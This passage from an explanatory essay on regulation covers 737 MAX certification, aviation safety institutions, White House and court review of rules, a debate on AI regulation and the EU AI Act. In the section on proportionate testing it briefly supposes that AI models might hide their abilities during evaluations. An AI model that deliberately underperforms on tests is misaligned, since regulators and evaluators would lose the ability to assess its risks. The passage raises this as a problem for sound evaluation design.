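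Inexperience made this worse. Only six of the 24 engineers overseeing Boeing were senior, and some of the others had little certification experience. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the inspector general found the agency still struggling with limited engineering resources after the crashes. But the House committee thought FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. If so, the agency had the expertise to catch this problem but did not use it.

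The representatives also worked under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff answered, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

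The effect of industry influence therefore seems to have been mainly indirect. It helped create a system in which representatives depended on Boeing and had little direct contact with the FAA, and in which Boeing could keep a dangerous design change from most of the officials who needed to know about it.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new representatives, who may speak to its staff directly. The law penalises managers who interfere with these representatives. It also limits the FAA's ability to delegate certification of new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them.

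These provisions do more to fix missing information than to make the representatives independent, since Boeing still pays them. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and layoffs.

Certification has become slower. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7, a smaller version, after almost a decade of review. The agency itself did or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, pilot warnings and assumptions about human behaviour. The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, with an improved version of the sensor that had failed in both crashes. *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), by the aviation research firm CAPA, describes it as the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 law. Customers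 had ordered 1,555 of them, so the delay was expensive. At least part of the delay was justified, because Boeing also had to redesign a system that keeps ice off the engines, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure.

On 5 January 2024, a manufacturing error caused a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, to blow out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair at the factory and put it back without the four bolts that secured it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers and also faulted the FAA's oversight.

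Taking work back from Boeing did not prevent this accident. The FAA had been issuing every new MAX's airworthiness certificate itself since November 2019, so its own inspectors had passed the Alaska plane. They could not see the missing bolts in a finished cabin, and Boeing had no record of the panel's removal. To catch such a mistake, inspectors have to watch production and check the records. A later audit by the inspector general found weaknesses in this kind of oversight, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth.

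The FAA also limited 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month. Such a limit can put far more pressure on Boeing than a fine. Boeing initially paid $12 million in 2015 to settle a series of enforcement cases, while its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. If a MAX sells for about $50 million, a limit that holds back nine planes a month delays about $450 million of sales each month. But for much of 2024 Boeing built fewer planes than the limit allowed, so the limit was not always what held production back.

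| Date | Who issues the final airworthiness certificates | MAX planes allowed per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | FAA for the 737 MAX | No limit |
| February 2022 | FAA for the 737 MAX and 787 | No limit |
| January 2024 | FAA for both | 38 |
| Autumn 2025 | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some planes | 42 |
| Late 2026 | Boeing for both, since 20 July | 47 |

FAA officials had tried to restore Boeing's authority in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria for the attempt, and that the case for the 787 was based on three inspections. Having the FAA and Boeing alternate weeks provided much better evidence, because it compared their inspectors in the same factories over the same period. The FAA (2026) announced that their findings on production quality had been "comparable" over eight months.

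This result has limits. Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors. Their findings would also be comparable if both groups missed the same defect, such as missing bolts. The trial covered only finished planes, while the fault in MCAS was in the design. Boeing kept its delegated design work throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years.

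Boeing completed a review with the FAA before raising 737 MAX output from 42 to 47 a month (CAPA, *Boeing taking 'longer than expected' to stabilise 737 MAX production rate*). In late October 2026, Boeing's chief executive said that production at 47 a month was still not stable and that the company planned to reach 52 in the second half of 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, 2026). A month later, the FAA still had to audit a new 737 assembly line before Boeing could deliver planes from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

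### A separate investigator

Aviation's best-known safeguard is an investigator that does not approve aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. When a US senator died in an airline crash in 1935, the Commerce Department investigated, even though it ran the navigation aids under suspicion. Congress tried separate investigators over the next decades and created the NTSB in 1967. The board was originally attached to the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, until a 1974 law made it fully independent.

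The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of issuing a binding order. Two years later a cargo door blew off another DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people.

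Even when the board is right about the FAA, the agency may not change how it works. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, the board found that Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire and that the FAA had failed to notice. The FAA then made much the same mistake with MCAS. The board's independence is also limited. President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

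### Reports without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, controllers and others. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who send them and removes their names before sharing the reports. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA usually won't fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

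Like the investigator, the reporting system depends on someone acting on its reports. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an American captain used the system to complain that the plane's manual was "almost criminally insufficient". In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA's data showed more than 15,000 cases of planes and helicopters coming too close together near that airport in about three years.

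### How much credit the institutions deserve

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 how often airline passengers die, worldwide, for each time somebody boards a plane.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million boardings |

Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century, even with both MAX crashes counted in the final period. In the United States, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the twenty years to 2018, according to an FAA fact sheet that the House committee quotes, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. These US figures are a poor measure of certification because they leave out both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines flying a plane the FAA had approved.

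Many other things improved during those fifty years, including engines, weather radar and flight simulators, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. The institutions' contribution is easiest to see where an investigation led to a specific fix. After crashes like TWA's, the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and US airlines now rarely have such accidents.

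Comparisons between countries suggest that better aircraft are only part of the explanation. Barnett and Reig Torra found that flying was about 36 times as risky in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, though airlines in both fly many of the same models. But the safest countries are also richer and have better airports and training. Private flying in the United States shares an investigator and a reporting system with the airlines, yet still has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours flown. The investigator and the reporting system therefore probably deserve a good part of the credit, but they need airlines with the money and discipline to act on their findings.

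They also need incidents to learn from. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so most hazards cause near misses before they kill anyone. MCAS caused one the day before the Lion Air crash, but the pilots had never heard of the software, so they couldn't report what it had done.

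## White House and court review of regulators

In the United States, a White House office can hold back an agency's rule until the agency shows that the rule is worth its cost, and federal judges can overturn decisions that an agency prepared badly. The office mostly restrains agencies that want to add rules, whereas lawsuits over environmental review have made agencies far more cautious than the law requires.

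### The White House office

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is a staff of about fifty within the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. Congress created it in 1980 to reduce paperwork. In 1981 President Reagan gave it much more power through an executive order, an instruction from the president to the agencies. The order barred agencies from proposing a rule unless its potential benefits to society outweighed its costs. The Cato Institute's *Harnessing Regulation* objected that the order did not explain how to show that benefits outweigh costs when many benefits cannot be put into numbers.

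President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993, and his version is still in force. It requires that benefits "justify" costs, which the Center for Progressive Reform, a critic of cost-benefit analysis, considers gentler wording. Agencies must also take into account benefits they cannot quantify and consider not regulating, according to HHS's text of *Executive Order #12866*.

OIRA reviews only "significant" rules, which include those that may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, conflict with another agency's work, change benefit programmes or raise new legal or policy issues. OIRA decides which rules qualify (Center for Effective Government). The agency must send OIRA the rule's text, a statement of why it is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For the most expensive rules, the agency must also quantify the effects as far as possible and compare the reasonable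 alternatives. OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule, with a possible 30-day extension, and the agency cannot publish it during the review (Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 12866 (Bill Clinton, 1993)*).

### How the analysis works

An agency estimates what would happen without the rule and what the rule would change, then converts the changes into dollars. For deaths it uses the "value of a statistical life", which is a price for small risks spread over many people, not for any particular person's life. Economists infer it mainly from wages. If 10,000 workers are each paid an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk of dying on the job, together they receive $10 million for one expected death.

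In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to remove about 90% of the lead still in leaded petrol. Its estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars, were roughly as follows.

| Effect | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5.9 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 0.9 |
| Better health in children | 0.6 |
| Less of other pollutants | 0.2 |
| Better fuel economy | 0.2 |
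| Cost to refiners and drivers | −0.6 |
| Net benefit | 7.2 |

The evidence on blood pressure was the newest and least certain, but the rule's benefits exceed its costs by $1.3 billion even without it.

The 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars fails the same test. The Department of Transportation put its cost at about $550–620 million a year, or $16–26 million for each death avoided, counting injuries as fractions of a death. The department then valued a life at about $9 million. It issued the rule anyway because Congress had ordered one in 2008, after a father backed over his two-year-old son. It also argued that the figures left out what it is like for a parent to kill their own child.

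For a critical risk, the probability is again a guess, but an agency can calculate how much a rule would have to reduce it to justify the rule's cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the rule breaks even if it cuts the annual chance by one in 10,000. The agency must then judge whether the rule would plausibly achieve that much.

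### Five hundred ways to save a life

The best-known evidence that governments need such analysis comes from *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), which collected published estimates for 587 measures and calculated what each cost per year of life saved. Some saved money as well as lives, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

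| Kind of measure | Median cost per year of life saved (1993 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |

The agencies differed just as widely, with a median of $23,000 for Federal Aviation Administration measures and $7.6 million for EPA measures.

In a 1996 follow-up, Tengs and John Graham took 185 of the measures and estimated how much the country spent on each. The spending totaled about $21.4 billion a year and prevented some 56,700 deaths. They calculated that the same money, spent on the most cost-effective measures first, would prevent about 60,200 more.

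Supporters of deregulation often misquoted the 60,000 as the number of people regulation kills each year. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling found that the government had never adopted most of the environmental rules in the sample, so there was no spending on them to redirect. The estimate also counts only deaths, which makes rules that mainly prevent illness or protect wildlife look wasteful. If an agency cancels an expensive rule for paper mills, the savings go to the mills' owners and customers, not to a vaccination programme. The studies show that the country's priorities were poor, but not that striking down expensive rules would save 60,000 lives.

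Graham ran OIRA from 2001 to 2006, so he had years to put his ideas into practice. The results are hard to judge because nobody can see which rules the agencies would have issued without review. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the research in 2008 and found little evidence that economic analysis had greatly improved American rules.

### Delay, access and inaction

OIRA can cause the delay it is supposed to guard against. In a 2013 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Curtis Copeland found that OIRA's reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. The camera rule reached OIRA in November 2011 and was still there in June 2013, when the Department of Transportation withdrew it for more work.

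Siegler (2011), in *Executive Order 12866*, recalls that Clinton had promised to end "back-door access" to the review process. OIRA now discloses its meetings with outsiders. Rena Steinzor and colleagues reviewed ten years of these records, up to 2011, and found that 65% of the outside participants represented industry and 12% represented public interest groups. OIRA accepts nearly every request for a meeting, so the imbalance probably reflects who has the resources to ask. It gives industry an opportunity for capture, but Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the rules shifted as a result before calling it capture.

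A bigger weakness is that OIRA reviews the rules agencies have written and seldom asks about those they should have written. Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz made this objection in 2006. If an agency ignores a serious danger, it sends OIRA nothing to review. OIRA hears little about the people a missing rule would have protected, much as the FDA hears little about patients who lack an unapproved drug. Graham tried to correct this with "prompt letters" that urged agencies to act. In a 2001 letter, he pressed the FDA to finish a rule on labelling trans fats, which it did in 2003. He sent only a few of these letters, and later heads of the office hardly used them.

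### Ten rules out for each new one

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one they propose. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), the order, also required the total cost of new regulations that fiscal year, minus the savings from repeals, to be "significantly less than zero". It covers guidance documents and memoranda as well as formal rules, but exempts military, national security and immigration matters.

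Trump also restored OIRA's 2003 guidelines for economic analysis, replacing a 2023 version. The older guidelines use higher discount rates, which make distant benefits count for less. A benefit of $1 billion in fifty years is worth about $370 million today at the 2023 rate of 2%, but only $34 million at 7%, the higher of the two 2003 rates. The higher rates therefore make it harder for rules against slow or long-delayed harms to pass review.

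Clinton's order remains in effect, but *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) argues that the ten-for-one requirement in practice replaces the comparison of costs and benefits with a comparison of costs alone. An agency proposing the lead rule today would have to find $600 million of savings elsewhere, even though the rule's benefits were thirteen times its cost. An agency that repealed the rule would get credit for saving $600 million. A cost-only budget ignores the harms that a rule prevents, whereas Crawford's over-cautious officials give too little weight to the benefits of new products.

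Fraas and his co-authors describe two other changes in the same direction. An October 2025 memo limits OIRA's review to 14 days for repealing rules that are unlawful on their face and 28 days for other repeals. In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines that gave the costs to business in dollars but put no figure on the health effects, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Costs are uncertain too, and when estimates are uncertain an agency should publish a range rather than omit them.

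OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in fiscal year 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1. It puts the savings at $211.8 billion in present value, equivalent to about $15 billion a year.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found these results much less substantial. OIRA counted every action that cut costs, however small, but counted actions that raised costs only if they were "significant". Guidance and similar documents, which are easy to withdraw and which new administrations routinely reverse, made up 428 of the 646 actions. The Treasury supplied 61% of the savings without changing any formal rules, largely by declaring old tax notices obsolete. Some of those notices concerned laws that Congress had repealed years before. The Department of Homeland Security rescinded chemical security standards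 whose legal authority had expired in 2023 and which nobody was spending money to comply with.

But agencies issued far fewer new rules. Final rules with large economic effects fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Part of the fall is normal after an election year, when outgoing officials hurry to finish their work, but 43 is also lower than the 70 in Biden's first year and the 54 in Obama's. The ten-for-one requirement therefore seems better at stopping new rules than at removing old ones that still matter. Nobody weighed the benefits, so it is impossible to say how many of the missing rules would have been worth having.

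Other counts give quite different results. The American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) puts net savings for the calendar year at $129.7 billion, mostly from two actions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counted only significant rules and found 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory ones in the first half of 2026, about two to one. A plan published in July 2026 listed 702 more rules to cut and projected savings of $1.5 trillion by the end of September (The Straits Times' *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026)). Most of the savings would come from repealing the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health.

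### Review of independent agencies

Clinton had exempted independent agencies, whose heads the president could not dismiss at will, from OIRA's review. In February 2025 Trump extended the review to them, including the nuclear regulator, and exempted only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy (the Federal Register's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025)). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened his power over independent agencies by ruling, six to three, that he could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy differences. The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026) reports that similar protections against dismissal cover officials at more than two dozen other agencies.

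There is a reasonable case for reviewing agencies that Congress insulated from political control, since their rules can cost as much as those of other agencies. But OIRA both checks the analysis and advances the president's priorities, and when the two conflict it usually puts the priorities first. Extending review to these agencies therefore also extends political control over them. Fraas and colleagues propose that a congressional body publish its own estimates for major rules and repeals, which would at least let the public see when the official analysis was poor.

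Britain and the European Union partly separated the two jobs. Britain set up its Regulatory Policy Committee in 2009, with outside experts who rated the quality of departments' evidence and published their opinions. They did not rule on the policy itself, and ministers could proceed after a bad rating. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, set up in 2015, checks the European Commission's assessments before the Commission proposes a law, including whether the burden is proportionate. The board rejected the assessment for a law on companies' supply chains twice in 2021, but the Commission proposed the law anyway in 2022. The board does not review what the European Parliament and national governments add later. Both bodies are more open than OIRA but have less power to stop a bad rule.

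### Environmental review in the courts

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires a federal agency to write a "detailed statement" before any major action that significantly affects the human environment. The requirement covers federal permits and funding as well as the government's own projects. The agency must describe the harm but need not choose the least harmful option.

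The first environmental impact statements were under ten typewritten pages. Opponents of a project could sue, arguing that a statement lacked detail, and whenever an agency lost, later statements had to meet the new standard. Roots of Progress, which follows a history by Eli Dourado, reports that courts also gradually stopped applying the words "major" and "human" in the law, so that it covered minor actions and the whole environment. Statements completed between 2013 and 2017 averaged 586 pages, plus 1,037 pages of appendices. The 136 statements that agencies finished in 2020 took an average of 1,763 days, or nearly five years.

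This could happen without any agency intending it. Suppose losing a lawsuit would cause delays costing a project $100 million, and a $2 million study would cut the chance of losing by five percentage points. The study would save $5 million on average, more than its price, so the agency commissions it. Other agencies then copy the study, and a judge may come to regard it as normal. This ratchet can operate without the disaster and public anger that drive Crawford's, as long as someone is willing to sue.

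The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building, found that agencies won about 80% of appeals over environmental reviews between 2013 and 2022, but that the appeal court's decision came on average more than four years after the review. A plaintiff who expects to lose may still sue if the delay is enough to stop the project. Full environmental impact statements make up less than 1% of reviews, and most projects need only a short form, so these averages describe the largest and most disputed projects. They also leave out any damage that the reviews prevented, which nobody has measured well.

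In June 2023 Congress limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and gave agencies two years to complete them. Appendices, which were already longer than the statements, don't count toward the page limit, and agencies can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant. More importantly, Congress didn't change plaintiffs' right to sue, so agencies still had good reason to write too much.

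The Supreme Court addressed that reason in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah, after a review of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court overturned the approval because the board had not said enough about the additional drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight participating justices disagreed with the lower court. The majority told courts to give agencies substantial deference on how much detail to include. It also said that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that a flawed review does not automatically cancel the approval.

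Reviews may have become faster. According to government figures published in January 2025, statements completed in 2024 took considerably less time than was typical in the 2010s. The 2023 limits can explain little of this, because many of those statements were already under way when the limits took effect. Counting only statements that began after June 2023 would also be misleading, because any of those completed in 2024 had to be quick. The court's decision should matter more than the page limits, because it lowers the risk that made agencies write so much. But it applies mainly to projects whose reviews are still in progress or in court, and nobody seems to have measured its effect yet.

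The executive branch has gone much further than Congress did in shortening environmental reviews. In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that allow about 28 days for a full environmental impact statement on some energy projects. Four weeks is very unlikely to be enough to learn much about a large mine, though five-year reviews were probably too long for most projects.

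### Would AI rules go the same way?

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok (not Alex Tabarrok, who criticised the FDA) uses NEPA as a warning to people who want governments to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He expects politicians to neglect that risk because most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election. But they have strong reasons to protect organised groups, such as copyright holders, and to build military AI. He therefore thinks regulation would slow useful applications and leave the most dangerous ones alone, much as governments restricted nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons.

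Tabarrok doubts that safety campaigners can overcome the bad incentives they acknowledge. He argues that the environmental movement of the 1970s succeeded about as well as any campaign could, yet its main law, NEPA, now obstructs clean energy. He says that NEPA has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar and wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Many AI safety proposals would require permits for models as NEPA does for construction, and he sees no reason to expect a better result.

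Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that campaigners are aware of these failures. Regulation often goes wrong, he wrote, "but we have to try", because the world is in even more danger without it. He had told colleagues that regulatory capture was the most likely outcome. He also thought the approach then in favour, in which companies test their models and add safeguards, could easily spare the large companies that most need restraint. He left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this.

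Richard Ngo, another participant, distrusts arguments that a risky remedy is worth trying because the alternative is worse. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may reasonably fear that the controls demanded by someone who puts it at 80% would bring totalitarianism, or leave AI to governments that handle it less safely than companies do. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who would probably die without it, but that argument is good only if catastrophe is that likely without regulation, which is what they disagree about.

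Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett, a more sceptical reader, estimated the harms and benefits of a one-year pause just before AI matches human abilities. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would quickly end death, about 0.7% of the people now alive would die because of the pause, and it would still be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo guessed that it would lower the chance by at least ten points. Barnett put the whole risk at not much more than ten percent, so he doubted that any measure could reduce it that much, though he thought a pause might reduce it by more than 0.7 points. The 0.7-point threshold is probably too high, since AI is unlikely to abolish death within a year, but neither offered evidence for the size of the reduction.

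Another reader asked why anyone would trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profit, more than governments. Tabarrok replied that owners do consider the distant future, because it affects what they can sell their assets for. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's price. This incentive doesn't work for critical risks, because owners can lose no more than the company is worth, however many people it harms.

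Kokotajlo does not want more AI regulation in general. His most ambitious proposal is a single international project under the United Nations. At a minimum, he would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, and to publish a document explaining what goals and limits each system is meant to have and the reasons to believe it has them. This would be a much lighter requirement than a permit, but NEPA also began with a requirement to write a statement. It became a barrier because anyone could challenge a statement's thoroughness in court and hold up the project while the case was heard. A law based on Kokotajlo's proposal could avoid this by punishing false statements and letting outside experts criticise weak ones, without delaying a model's release until a court found the document thorough enough. But such a law could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous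 system that it had described honestly.

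## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It sets separate duties for AI systems and for the models inside them. A model is essentially a set of learned numbers, called weights, and a system is a product built around one or more models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, legislators first wrote rules only for systems with a specific purpose and added the rules for models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

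The Act's requirements for an AI system depend on how people use it. The Act bans a few uses. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* gives the example of scraping facial images from the internet. The Act classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and the running of critical infrastructure. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must check its training data, keep records, test for accuracy and make sure a person can overrule the software. For most high-risk uses, the company itself certifies that it complies.

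| Layer | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Don't sell or use the system | February 2025, with additions in December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | Risk management, records, human oversight | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| All general-purpose models | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training content | August 2025 |
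| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | August 2025 |

General-purpose models, like the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Their developers don't need permission to release them, unlike drug companies, which need it to sell a drug. Developers must test the models and keep the evidence themselves, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can check it.

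### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Systemic risk means that the model could cause serious harm across the EU. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. A model with 120 billion weights trained on the same data would need about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, though it would hardly be more dangerous.

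A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. At the same time, the developer can argue that the model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the upper group. Once the Commission has formally designated a model, the developer must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. One route begins with the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that can alert the Commission if a simple majority agrees. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists some of the criteria for designation, such as the size of the model, the size of its training data and the number of registered users. The Commission may also change the threshold itself.

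Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But a model's abilities also depend on the quality of its data, on how its developer refines it after the main training, and on how much computing it uses to answer a question. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a Californian law with a threshold ten times higher, expects models below that threshold to overtake today's best ones soon. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴, which the presumption would not cover. The Commission could correct this by designating the newer model, but only if it finds out about it.

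### How much testing is proportionate

Under EU law, a measure's burden must be no greater than its purpose requires. This principle of proportionality binds the Commission, so a company can challenge an excessive demand in court. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain its three tests. A measure must be suitable, meaning effective enough at achieving a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning no equally effective measure would restrict people less. And it must be balanced, meaning its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. This last test is easier for regulators to meet than Reagan's order, which required benefits to exceed costs. The courts also give regulators some discretion over complex technical questions.

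The article, published in *Science* in February 2026, applies these tests to evaluations of AI models. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), nine of the article's 22 authors work at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation suitable if the regulator can learn enough from it about a particular risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences between models, test abilities relevant to the harm, and meet the usual standards of measurement. To decide what is necessary, the regulator compares how much evaluations reveal and how much money, computing, staff time and access to sensitive parts of the model they require. If two are equally informative, the regulator may require only the less burdensome one. Balancing then means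 choosing among the remaining evaluations according to how dangerous the model seems and how certain that estimate is.

They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest of three tests, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help would probably fail in reality, but success is only weak evidence that it could help a real criminal. A model that succeeds would next be tested on BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts but harder to set up, and perhaps on CyberGym, which covers far more flaws and seems to cost the most to run.

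The article gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how testing in stages saves money. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 98 of them pass the easy test, along with 360 of the 900 harmless models. Only two of the 542 models that fail are dangerous (about 0.4%), compared with 98 of the 458 that pass (about 21%). If the easy test costs €10,000 and the hard one €500,000, giving the hard test only to models that pass the easy one costs about €239,000 per model on average, less than half the cost of giving every model the hard test.

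The weak point is the small group of dangerous models that fail the easy test. If testers prompt the models badly, or some models hide their abilities, 20 dangerous models might fail instead of two, raising their share of the failures from 0.4% to 3.6%. Even 0.4% could be too high for a critical risk, since it exceeds the 0.25% limit in the earlier example with a loss of 10,000. Mougan and colleagues partly accept this point, since they want testing to continue until the evaluators are confident enough, but they let the regulator decide how much confidence is enough.

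They also suggest weighing the burden relative to the size of the company, which is harder to defend. A small company can build a dangerous model too, and its lack of money doesn't protect the people the model might harm. It is reasonable to offer small companies help with a test, but their size is a poor reason to let them skip it.

### What compliance costs

Critics say the Act overreaches by putting expensive duties on ordinary software. The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the law, and they cover only high-risk systems because the rules on AI models did not exist yet. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected the first draft of the Commission's impact assessment.

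Consultants working for the Commission imagined a typical system that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated the hours that each duty would take and multiplied them by wages. A company that was not already doing any of the required work would pay about €29,000, or 17% of the system's cost. The Commission estimated only €6,000–7,000, or about 4%, largely because it expected companies to do much of the work anyway. It added €3,000–7,500 for verifying compliance and €5,000–8,000 a year for human oversight, which the system's users would pay. A company without a quality management system would also need €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

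The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of much technology regulation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years by applying the 17% to forecasts of AI spending. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the consultants' study, objected that 17% was the figure for a company starting from nothing, and that only 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. If the share is 10%, the same method gives about €3 billion.

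The think tank made a better point when it warned that one high-risk product could cost a small company up to €400,000. That is roughly the highest estimate for a new quality management system plus a year's maintenance. A company with fifty high-risk systems could spread a €330,000 set-up cost at €6,600 per system, but a company with one would pay the full amount, almost twice what the system cost to develop. Peltzman described this advantage for large firms.

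Nobody has been able to check these forecasts against experience, because the high-risk duties have never applied. None of the estimates includes a value for the harm the duties would prevent.

### The Omnibus delay

In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still opposed delaying the Act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of changes to digital laws. The resulting Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

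Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply with rules before the details were settled. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and the European standards bodies responsible for turning such terms into technical requirements were running late. Many countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the rules for models. The Commission expected its whole package, which also dealt with data and privacy rules, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

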